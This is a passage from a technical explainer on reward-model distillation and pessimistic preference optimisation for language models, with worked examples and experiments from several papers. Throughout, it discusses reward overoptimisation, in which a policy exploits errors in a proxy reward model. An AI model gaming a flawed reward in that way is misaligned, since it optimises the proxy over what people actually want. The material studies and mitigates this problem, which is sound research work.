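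This procedure still produces a proxy with its own errors, which a policy can exploit. Reward-model distillation instead trains the policy itself to match the scores, so there is no new scorer and no separate round of optimisation against one.

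## How does reward-model distillation work?

Distillation usually means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In reward-model distillation, the teacher is a reward model and the student is the policy. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities until its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), agrees with the teacher's scores. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed the method to correct a flaw in DPO, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, February 2025).

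### DPO with one label per pair

Most preference datasets record only one judgement, or a few, for each pair of answers. Take a pair with one label, and let s be the log-ratio, the amount by which training has shifted the policy's log odds towards the preferred answer:

s = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−βs)). With β = 0.1, it falls from 0.69 at s = 0 to 0.31 at s = 10, 0.007 at s = 50 and 0.00005 at s = 100. The loss keeps falling as s grows, so DPO has no finite optimum here. At s = 50, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 5 × 10²¹.

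Several labels would fix this if they disagreed. If four people judged the pair and one dissented, the average loss would be lowest at s = 11, where the implicit reward predicts a 75% preference. With a single label, the observed preference is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model predicts only when the reward gap is infinite. A larger β doesn't help, because it strengthens the KL penalty relative to a given reward, but no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward.

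Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple policy that has a separate parameter for every answer and is trained on pairs that have no answers in common. They show that this policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected answer a probability of zero and every preferred answer any probability above zero.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so its average true reward is 0.675. The data contain one pair, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. A policy that gives a and c 0.5 each is therefore optimal for DPO, as is one that gives c 0.99 and a 0.01, although the first policy's average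 true reward is only 0.5.

So very bad policies can tie for the lowest loss, but training won't necessarily find them. Real policies also share parameters between answers. Fisch and colleagues argue that the simple case is still fairly realistic, because a policy has billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs to constrain them.

### How preferred answers lose probability

To see where DPO training leads, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which draws each word independently and ignores word order. Each word has a weight, and a higher weight makes the word more likely everywhere. Each DPO training step changes a word's weight in proportion to its count in the preferred answer minus its count in the rejected one.

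Suppose the vocabulary has five words, all equally likely at the start. The preferred answer is "rain is likely today" and the rejected one is "rain is unlikely today". "Rain", "is" and "today" appear once in each answer, so their logits don't change. The logit of "likely" rises and the logit of "unlikely" falls by the same amount. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, "likely" gains more probability than "unlikely" loses. The difference comes from the other three words, which are also part of the preferred answer.

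| Log-ratio s | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | Probability of "rain is likely today" | Probability of "likely likely likely likely" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.0020 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.00007 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.0000003 | 0.92 |

The preferred sentence gains a little at first and then collapses. The loss improves all the way, because the rejected sentence collapses even faster.

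Fisch and colleagues prove two general results about this model. An upper bound on the preferred answer's probability never rises during training, and probability moves to strings containing only the word whose count differs most between the two answers. The effect is strongest when the two answers are nearly the same. Stopping early is therefore an awkward compromise, because the policy degenerates on near-identical pairs while it is still learning from the others.

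A real language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it can separate the two answers in other ways. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answers fell substantially when they trained models with DPO.

### Matching the teacher's scores

Distillation gives each pair a finite target. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the loss is

distillation loss = ( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − β·s )²

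where r is the teacher's score and s is the log-ratio between y₁ and y₂, defined as before. The loss uses only differences in score, so the normalising term Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO.

Suppose the teacher scores the preferred answer 1.2 higher, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 77%. With β = 0.1, the target for the log-ratio s is 1.2/0.1 = 12. The loss is 1.44 at the start (s = 0), 0.04 at s = 10 and zero at s = 12, where training on this pair stops. At s = 50 the loss would be 14.4, whereas the DPO loss would be almost zero.

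The pairs need no human labels, only scores from the teacher, so developers can use as many as they can score. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, which makes distillation much simpler than PPO. The teacher can also be much larger than the policy because it is only used during training. In DPO, the policy is itself the implicit reward model, so the two are the same size.

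The teacher usually learns from the same singly labelled pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so its score gaps could in principle also grow without limit. Fisch and colleagues reply that a reward model's outputs are finite and that explicit reward models are easier to regularise. But a finite gap can still be far too large. If a developer overtrains the teacher until it gives a gap of 5, the target log-ratio is 50 and the policy ends up about where DPO would have taken it. Distillation thus moves overfitting into the reward model, where developers can limit it by stopping training early or penalising large scores, without directly restricting what the policy writes.

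A finite target doesn't require a teacher either. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe many methods as moving the policy's implicit reward gap towards a target. The target is infinite in DPO, while IPO (identity preference optimisation), an alternative to DPO, uses the same finite number for every pair. Another variant assumes that each label is correct with some probability, say 0.9, which gives a target of log 9, about 2.2. Distillation uses the teacher's reward gap as the target, so a clear preference gets a bigger target than a marginal one.

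Constant targets can also conflict. Suppose three answers are ranked and IPO sets a target gap of 1 for each of the three pairs. No scores can satisfy all three targets, because the gap between first and third must equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise has neighbouring gaps of 2/3 and a total spread of 4/3. Without the pair of first and third, the spread would be 2, so adding a consistent preference shrinks the spread the policy learns. Distillation avoids this conflict because its targets are differences between the teacher's scores, which always add up.

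### When the match gives the best policy

Fisch and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that minimising the distillation loss gives the same policy as solving the KL-penalised objective with the teacher as the reward. The optimal policy for that objective, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, matches the teacher's gap on every pair, so its loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same log odds between every two answers, and since probabilities sum to one, it must be the same policy.

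The theorem assumes that the teacher's scores are finite and that the reference policy gives every possible answer some probability. It also assumes that the training pairs cover every possible answer to every prompt. That last assumption is very demanding. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and a dataset contains perhaps a few hundred thousand. (Strictly, the pairs need only link all the answers together in chains, but every answer still has to appear.)

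Without coverage, distillation shares some of DPO's problems. In the example with answers a, b and c, suppose the teacher correctly scores b 0.5 below a, and c never appears in the training pairs. With β = 0.1, the loss fixes the odds of a over b at about 148 to 1 but doesn't constrain c, so a policy that gives c 99% of the probability can still have zero loss.

Distillation can also fail with the bag-of-words policy. If "rain is likely today" and its rejected partner are the only training pair, distillation moves the weights in the same direction as DPO and stops at s = 12. By then the preferred sentence has a probability of about one in 70 million. A finite target keeps the preferred sentence from becoming this improbable only if other training pairs show that "likely likely likely likely" scores badly.

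The theorem doesn't cover how well a real policy generalises, as it must, from the answers it was trained on to all the others. Continuing to sample new pairs from the policy as it changes can help. Sun and colleagues show that the squared loss then has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of the others. Distillation and reinforcement learning therefore train towards the same policy and differ mainly in which answers they learn from.

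Theorem 1 also means that plain distillation copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher overrates lists, the policy with zero loss writes too many lists. Distillation from one teacher fixes DPO's infinite rewards but does not prevent overoptimisation of a flawed proxy.

### Optimising for the worst teacher

Fisch and colleagues therefore replace the single teacher with a set S of plausible ones. The pessimistic objective is

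maximise over π: the lowest value, over all r in S, of [ average of r under π − average of r under π_ref − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The trained policy should improve on the reference policy even according to the teacher that gives it the lowest score. Subtracting the reference policy's average score under each teacher removes that teacher's arbitrary zero point, so a teacher can't determine the worst case just by scoring every answer lower.

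The reference policy has a value of zero under every teacher, so the best policy for this objective has a worst-case value of at least zero. If S contains an accurate reward model, the best policy is therefore at least as good as the reference by that model's scores, even if nobody knows which teacher is accurate.

Pessimism can also reduce the data coverage a method needs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that guarantees for methods such as DPO, which rely on their estimated reward for every answer, depend on how well the data cover the answers of every policy under consideration. Guarantees for pessimistic methods depend only on how well the data cover one good policy that the developer hopes to match. A pessimistic method needs less data about bad answers because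 it avoids answers whose quality is uncertain.

To solve the objective, start with a single reward r and its optimal policy π_r. From the derivation of DPO, the highest achievable average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z, and r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging r over the reference policy's answers gives

average of r under π_ref = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) + β log Z

Subtracting this from β log Z cancels the Z terms and leaves

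best achievable value for r = β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)

This is the forward KL, even though the objective contains the reverse KL. (For several prompts, both sides are averages over the prompts.)

For example, with two answers, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a teacher that scores the answers 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Its average reward is 0.23 above the reference policy's, and the penalty is 0.11, so its value is 0.12. The forward KL is also 0.12.

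Theorem 2 applies this identity to the whole set S. Suppose that choosing the policy first and the worst teacher second gives the same value as choosing in the opposite order. Then the pessimistic problem reduces to finding the teacher with the lowest achievable value, which is the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference in forward KL. That teacher's optimal policy is the solution.

### A gap in the theorem for finite sets

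The theorem can fail if S is a finite list of teachers. Keep the two answers, the uniform reference and β = 1, but use two teachers, one scoring the answers (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). If the policy gives the first answer a probability p, its value is p − 0.5 − KL under one teacher and 0.5 − p − KL under the other. The lower of the two is

−|p − 0.5| − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The worst-case value is highest at p = 0.5, where it is zero, so the worst-case optimum is the reference policy. The two teachers' optimal policies have p = 0.73 and p = 0.27. Both have a forward KL of 0.12, so either would qualify under Theorem 2, but both are poor choices, with a worst-case value of −0.34.

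The error comes from swapping the order of the maximum and minimum. A minimax theorem permits this only under certain conditions, usually including that both sets of choices are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. The set of policies is convex, but a list of two teachers isn't. In their appendix, Fisch and colleagues justify the swap by saying that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. (It is concave in the policy, as the swap requires.) They define S as a list of k reward models and never state a condition on it.

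Liu and colleagues use the same exchange for a closely related objective and do state the conditions. They assume that the set of reward models is compact and that the objective is "convex-like" on it. The second condition holds whenever the set is convex. Ky Fan proved the minimax theorem behind this step in 1953, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), another paper on preference training, states it with the same two requirements.

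The theorem is easy to repair by adding all weighted averages of the teachers to S. This leaves the pessimistic objective unchanged, because for any fixed policy, a weighted average never gives a lower value than the worst of its teachers. It also makes the exchange valid. The solution is then the optimal policy for some weighted average of the teachers, with weights that bring that policy as close as possible to the reference. In the example, the equal average scores both answers 0.5, and its optimal policy is the reference, which is the correct solution.

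Averaging doesn't always return the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and two teachers score three answers (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The teachers agree that the third answer is bad but disagree about which of the two good answers is better.

| Policy | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Value under teacher 1 | Value under teacher 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
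| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for teacher 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Optimal for the average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The optimal policy for the teachers' average reward avoids the bad answer, on which the teachers agree, and stays neutral where they disagree. The theorem as Fisch and colleagues state it would instead give one teacher's policy, which the other teacher scores lower than the reference policy.

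The original statement does hold for some finite sets. If one teacher scores two answers (1, 0) and another scores them (3, 0), both rank the first answer higher, and the policy of the teacher with the smaller margin is the worst-case optimum. The statement can fail when teachers rank the answers differently, which is also when pessimism matters most.

### The loss used in training

The constrained problem in Theorem 2 is still too hard to solve directly for a language model. Fisch and colleagues relax it into a loss with two terms:

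pessimistic distillation loss = the lowest distillation loss over the teachers in S + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The policy learns from whichever teacher it already matches best, while the forward KL, weighted by γ, pulls it towards the reference. Fisch and colleagues choose the nearest teacher for each small batch of training examples, so the teacher can change from batch to batch.

The forward KL is easy to estimate. Apart from a constant, it is the average of −log π(y|x) over answers sampled from the reference policy, which is the ordinary language-modelling loss on those answers. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any answer the reference policy could produce. The reverse KL penalises this much less. For the policy that gives a and c 0.5 each and b nothing, the reverse KL is only 0.86 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

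The extra forward KL term also determines the probability of answers that never appear in the training pairs. In the example where the teacher's scores fix the odds of a over b but don't constrain the probability of c, the forward KL is smallest when c keeps its reference probability of 0.1. If γ is small, the policy then assigns a probability of about 0.89 to a, and its average true reward rises from 0.675 to about 0.90. Unseen answers no longer gain probability by accident, although this calculation again assumes that the policy can set each probability separately.

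The loss is pessimistic even with one teacher. Fisch and colleagues show that its solution also solves the constrained problem for a larger set of rewards, which contains every reward whose gaps are within some average squared error of the teacher's. A larger γ permits a larger error, so the policy acts on the teacher's preferences more weakly. In the two-answer example with scores of 1 and 0, γ = 1 reduces the policy's log-ratio from 1 to 0.90, and γ = 10 reduces it to 0.45.

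This larger set is convex when there is one teacher, because the average of two rewards close to the teacher is also close to it. The objection to Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply in that case. With several teachers, the set is a union of separate neighbourhoods and may not contain the average of two rewards from different neighbourhoods.

The practical loss then has the same weakness as the theorem. With the opposed teachers (1, 0) and (0, 1), the loss is lower near either teacher's policy than at the reference. At γ = 1 the policy settles at p = 0.71 or p = 0.29, with a worst-case value of about −0.30, and no finite γ brings it to 0.5. Adding the teachers' mean score to S as an extra teacher would fix this case without running another reward model. When the teachers are less evenly opposed, the right average may need unequal weights, which a developer would have to search for.

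### Pessimistic DPO

The forward KL can also be added to DPO, with no teacher at all:

pessimistic DPO loss = DPO loss + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The set of plausible rewards now contains every implicit reward whose DPO loss is close to the minimum. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 50 brings a pair's loss to within 0.007 of its limit of zero, so the set includes moderate rewards as well as infinite ones. The forward KL favours the moderate ones because they leave the policy closer to the reference.

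Fisch and colleagues calculate where pessimistic DPO stops training in a simplified case, holding the preferred answer's probability fixed and estimating the forward KL from the answers in the dataset. The log-ratio stops growing when the predicted chance that the rejected answer wins has fallen to γ/β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, that chance is 10% and the log-ratio is 22. This finite target prevents infinite rewards, but it is the same for every pair, as in IPO, so pessimistic DPO doesn't distinguish a clear preference from a marginal one.

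Liu and colleagues derived almost the same loss in a different way. They look for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, which is chosen to give the policy a low score while still fitting the preference data. Under the convexity condition, this problem simplifies to minimising the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which raises the probability of answers from a chosen baseline policy. If the baseline is the reference policy, the result is pessimistic DPO. In their experiments, they instead imitate the preferred answers in the dataset.

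In the three-answer example, using the preferred answer as the imitation baseline sends all the probability to a, the best possible result, while using the reference policy leaves c at 0.1. But imitating preferred answers relies on those answers being good, so a mislabelled pair would teach the policy to copy the worse answer. Liu and colleagues also explain that tuning β can't replace the imitation term because, for any one pair, β changes only the size of the DPO gradient, while the imitation loss changes its direction.

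They prove that for their original adversarial objective, the shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is more useful for showing how fast the shortfall shrinks than for estimating how much data a project needs.

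### Choosing the teachers

The guarantee for the pessimistic objective depends on S containing at least one reasonable approximation to people's preferences. A small set may not contain one, while a very large set almost certainly does but will also contain some reward model that scores any given change to the policy poorly, so the policy will barely move from the reference. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that includes a good approximation, but developers can't check whether a set includes one without knowing the true preferences.

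As with ensembles, pessimism can't correct an error that every teacher shares, so reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are a weak choice for S. Fisch and colleagues' experiments used teachers trained on data with different length biases.

Barla and colleagues build pessimism from an ensemble of policies, which avoids the need to choose reward models. Their method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), splits the preference data into separate parts and uses LoRA adapters to train a DPO-style policy on each. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member of the ensemble gives it, after a correction for each prompt. To sample from this policy exactly, the system draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. It discards more answers when the members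 disagree more. A distilled policy avoids this extra computation because only one model runs after training.

PEPO takes the worst case separately for each answer, whereas the pessimistic objective of Fisch and colleagues averages each teacher's scores over all the policy's answers before taking the worst case. For the two teachers whose scores differed on the good answers, the lowest scores for the three answers are 0, 0 and −1. The optimal policy gives the bad answer a probability of 0.16 under those scores and 0.10 under the averaged scores. Taking the minimum for each answer is therefore more cautious, and here it gives up some of an improvement that both teachers' scores support.

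## How well does distillation withstand biased preference data?

A finite target protects a policy only if the teacher's scores are sound, and a teacher trained on unrepresentative comparisons can learn the wrong preferences. Fisch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference data with a deliberate length bias.

### Seven datasets with different length biases

The gold reward model, called the oracle, was trained on human comparisons from TL;DR, the Reddit summary dataset, and then used to relabel every pair. It gave the longer summary the higher reward in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens.

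The researchers then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in 20% of pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. They changed no labels, so each pair still records the oracle's real preference, and only the mix of pairs is unrepresentative. For the 20% set, a pair had to be about six times as likely to be selected if the shorter summary won.

A reward model that had learned the oracle's preferences exactly would therefore fit all seven sets. One that had learned "shorter is better" would also fit most of the first set, but would judge summaries badly in general. The test is easier than one with biased annotators, because their labels would be wrong.

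| Method | Teachers | Forward KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | none | no |
| IPO | none | no |
| Pessimistic DPO | none | yes |
| Distillation | one | no |
| Pessimistic distillation | one | yes |
| Ensemble distillation | five | yes |

The single teacher learned from the same biased set as the policy. For the ensemble, the researchers drew five subsets from that set and trained one teacher on each. Across the five subsets, the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. All reward models and policies started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model.

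Each policy trained for 10,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step, or about five passes through its data. The researchers used a validation set to choose β separately for each method and bias level. This tuning probably makes every method look better than it would in practice, because a developer with biased preference data may have no unbiased score to tune against.

Every method improved on the starting model at every bias level. When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. These cases are hard because the oracle tends to score longer summaries higher. When the longer summary was preferred 70% or 80% of the time, distillation from one teacher without the penalty scored highest and again beat DPO and IPO significantly.

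Pessimism without a teacher added little. Pessimistic DPO also has finite targets, so the advantage of distillation seems to come from the teacher's scores and not just from keeping the implicit reward finite. But the forward KL penalty did, as intended, slow the fall in the probability of the preferred answers and keep the policy closer to the reference, with or without a teacher. Pessimistic DPO also avoided IPO's trouble with consistent preferences. In a toy problem with three ranked answers, adding the comparison between first and third hardly changed the policy's probabilities.

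The confidence intervals account for the sampling of test examples but not for differences between training runs. In pilot runs the random seed made little difference, but checking this for every method was too expensive.

### Which teacher the policy follows

For each training example, Fisch and colleagues recorded which of the five teachers best matched the policy's implicit reward. When shorter summaries won most of the training pairs, the closest teacher was often one trained on data where longer summaries won, and vice versa. The researchers suggest the ensemble succeeds because the policy can learn from teachers that don't share the bias of its own training data.

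A likely reason is that the loss picks the teacher closest to the policy, which at the start is the one with the smallest score gap. Suppose the shorter of two summaries is better by 1 point on content. A teacher that favours short summaries adds 0.8, for a gap of 1.8, while one that favours long summaries subtracts 0.8, for a gap of 0.2. The policy's implicit gap starts at zero, so the two distillation losses are 3.24 and 0.04. The loss therefore picks the second teacher, and each training step moves the policy closer to it. If shorter summaries win 80% of the pairs, most of the data push the policy towards the teacher that favours long summaries.

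When longer summaries win most pairs, the same process would lead the policy to teachers that favour short ones. But the oracle also scores longer summaries higher, so the ensemble would be correcting a preference that agrees with the oracle, which could explain why one teacher did better there. If so, the ensemble counteracts whichever length preference dominates the data, whether or not that preference is right.

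The researchers could build this ensemble only because they knew that the bias concerned length. A developer who doesn't suspect that the data overrepresent, say, flattering answers has no reason to sort the pairs by flattery. Sorting also limits how much data can be used. If the longer summary wins in 20% of 30,000 pairs, there are 6,000 such pairs, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs. The researchers also tried an ensemble that doesn't require knowing the bias, made of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, but it brought no improvement. Those checkpoints all learned from the same biased pairs, so they probably shared most of their errors.

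The experiment on biased data yields one oracle score for each method and bias level. It doesn't trace how the gold score changes with KL divergence, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton did for best-of-n and PPO, so it can't show whether distillation delays the point at which further optimisation makes a policy worse.

### Distillation and DPO without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without adding a bias, and used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the answers. Ensemble distillation beat the starting model on 65.8% of prompts, single-teacher distillation on 65.6% and DPO on 64.2%. In direct comparisons, ensemble distillation won 49.7% of the time against DPO and lost 46.9%. Single-teacher distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time against the other.

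These differences are small. A lead of 2.8 percentage points would need about 4,700 independent comparisons to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Distillation did about as well as DPO on ordinary data in this test.

Sun and colleagues, at NVIDIA, got a worse result with the same squared loss. A 340-billion-parameter reward model scored several answers to each of 120,000 prompts, and each training pair matched the highest-scoring answer with a random one. The same reward model was the teacher and evaluated the finished policies, so the teacher's scores had no errors by the test's standard. Even so, the distilled 8-billion-parameter policy beat the starting model on only 63.3% of prompts, compared with 70.5% for DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter policies, the figures were 72.1% and 81.7%.

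The squared error may be to blame. Sun and colleagues also tried a loss that compares the preference probabilities implied by the two gaps, using a KL divergence. With the same teacher and pairs, it reached 69.1% and 78.7%, much closer to DPO. The two losses weight mistakes very differently:

| Teacher's gap | Policy's gap | Squared error | KL between the implied preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
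| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the policy and the teacher both give the winner a probability close to 1 of being the better answer. In the second, the policy ranks the wrong answer higher. The squared loss penalises both errors equally, so much of the training can go towards matching the exact size of gaps that are already large enough.

Value-based calibration instead rescales the targets. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides each score gap by the standard deviation of the teacher's scores for that prompt. A gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 both become a target of 2. This stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training, but a trivial difference between near-identical answers can then move the policy as much as a large difference on another prompt.

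Value-based calibration was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on sampled answers, against DPO given the same teacher's rankings. With GPT-4 as judge, its win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on Reddit summaries. Two doctoral students, judging a sample of 100 prompts, also preferred it, by 37.5% to 30.5% on dialogue and 45.5% to 28.5% on summaries. When the policies trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, value-based calibration still won 54.3% of comparisons and lost 37.8%.

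Mao and colleagues attribute the larger gain on summaries to the teacher's higher accuracy there, 73.3% compared with 67.8% on dialogue. That is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it. Their loss also gives extra weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst, so the scaled targets may not account for the whole improvement.

### Regression on fresh answers

All these policies learned from a fixed set of answers. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the squared loss as a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to match the score gaps. The log-ratio measures the change from the current policy, not from the original reference. If every round fitted the scores exactly, ten rounds would produce the same policy as one round with β a tenth as large. Without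 a separate penalty, the policy therefore moves further from the reference with every round.

The results for 2.8-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries were as follows, with GPT-4 comparing the summaries with human-written ones:

| Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
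| PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

DPO learned from the original human comparisons, while the other methods sampled new answers and used the reward model. DPO reached about the same reward-model score as PPO but won far less often and moved more than twice as far from the starting model. Iterative DPO is a better comparison for REBEL because it also samples new pairs of answers, but learns only which one scored higher. REBEL's lead of 7 percentage points over iterative DPO (8 with 1.4-billion-parameter models) suggests that the size of the score gap is useful too.

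A second experiment compares the offline loss with DPO. In the first round, the current policy is still the reference policy, so REBEL's loss is the ordinary distillation loss. Gao, Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one such round with REBEL, and compared it with DPO trained on the same pairs, the best and worst of five answers as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate was 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO. Without the adjustment, the rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, which suggests that REBEL did about as well as DPO with shorter answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO scored 34.0.

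Two more rounds raised the adjusted AlpacaEval rate to 49.7% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0. The researchers suspect overfitting to the training data. Overoptimisation against ArmoRM could produce the same pattern.

Sun and colleagues observed overoptimisation when they trained on fresh answers. When the true judge supplied the scores, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the squared loss beat the starting model on 77.9% of prompts. When they replaced the judge with a reward model trained on its preferences, the rate dropped to 57.3%, and for a 70-billion-parameter policy it dropped from 78.5% to 52.6%. The learned reward model's score kept rising during training while the true judge's score fell. The policy had copied the reward model's errors, as the theory of distillation predicts. DPO, trained directly on the same preference data, reached 70.5% with the smaller policy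 and 81.7% with the larger.

### When preferences change after training

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026; first released in September 2025) adds a different kind of pessimism to REBEL. Its method, DRO-REBEL, guards against the worst distribution of training examples within a chosen distance of the real one, rather than against the worst of several teachers, as Fisch and colleagues' objective does.

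The three versions measure that distance differently. The KL version weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where the developer chooses τ. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. The chi-squared version ignores examples below a loss threshold, which it recalculates for each batch. The Wasserstein version penalises the policy if small changes to an example would change its loss sharply. Reweighting can't correct a teacher that overrates lists on every prompt, because the inflated scores remain the targets.

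Sahu and Wells prove that, with linear rewards and a simple form of policy, the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for robust versions of DPO shrank only as 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the new bound falls by a factor of about 100 and the earlier ones by a factor of 10.

In one test, GPT-2 policies learned from preferences that weighted expressing anger at 0.1 and expressing fear at 0.9. The researchers then scored the policies' answers to 64 prompts while varying the weight on anger from 0 to 1. DPO and ordinary REBEL did well near the training weights but much worse farther from them. The robust versions of REBEL held up better than the robust versions of DPO, and the chi-squared version was the most stable.

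When the score is a weighted average, a fixed policy's result changes linearly with the weight. That part of the test therefore contains only two measurements per policy, its scores for anger and fear. A robust policy does well across the whole range if it also expresses anger, which the training preferences rewarded only slightly. The ranking was similar with a geometric average and in a larger test, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was scored on five measures of quality, three of them absent from training.

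Ordinary REBEL deteriorated in this experiment much as DPO did, even though it has a numerical target for every pair. In the length experiment, the same oracle labelled the pairs and judged the result, so a good teacher could recover the right preferences from an unrepresentative sample. In this experiment, the preferences changed after training, so even a perfect teacher of the old preferences would have given the policy the wrong targets.

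## How does a text-generation loss regularise a reward model's hidden states?

Distillation copies a reward model's errors into the policy, and PPO exploits them, so both methods would benefit from a reward model that scores unfamiliar text more accurately. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) for this purpose. The model is trained to keep predicting text while it learns to score answers.

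### How a new head distorts old features

A reward model's head starts with random weights, while the layers beneath it (the backbone) already capture a lot about text. Developers usually train both together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that training both can leave a network less accurate on unfamiliar inputs than training the head alone.

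A small network with two inputs shows why. It computes a feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its head outputs v · h. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the feature needs no change and the head only has to learn v = 2. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

If training changes only the head, v rises to 2 and the network is right about every input. If training changes everything, starting from v = 0, then v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was always 0 in the training data. The network still fits the training examples perfectly, but it adds 1.25 for each unit of x₂ instead of 2. This happens because training increased the feature's weight only in the direction that the data cover, and fitted the head to that larger weight.

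The distortion doesn't depend on large early gradients from the random head, which people often blame, though they may make it worse. Kumar and colleagues prove, for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, that the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training, even with infinitesimally small steps and a head that starts at zero. Stopping early therefore doesn't avoid this error.

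They also tested image classifiers on ten datasets that differed from the training data. Full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy on these and training only the head averaged 66.2%, although full fine-tuning was better on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%). Training the head first and then the whole network was best on both, with 68.9% on the ten datasets and 85.7% on familiar images. In the small example, this works because a head that has already reached v = 2 leaves no error for the later training to correct, so b₁ does not change.

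Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models, using 8,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are both out-of-distribution. HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench pairs record human preferences between chatbot answers.

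| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen backbone, only the head trained | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment but not on MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so the 3.7-point gap represents roughly eight of them. These results are weak evidence that distortion harms reward models.

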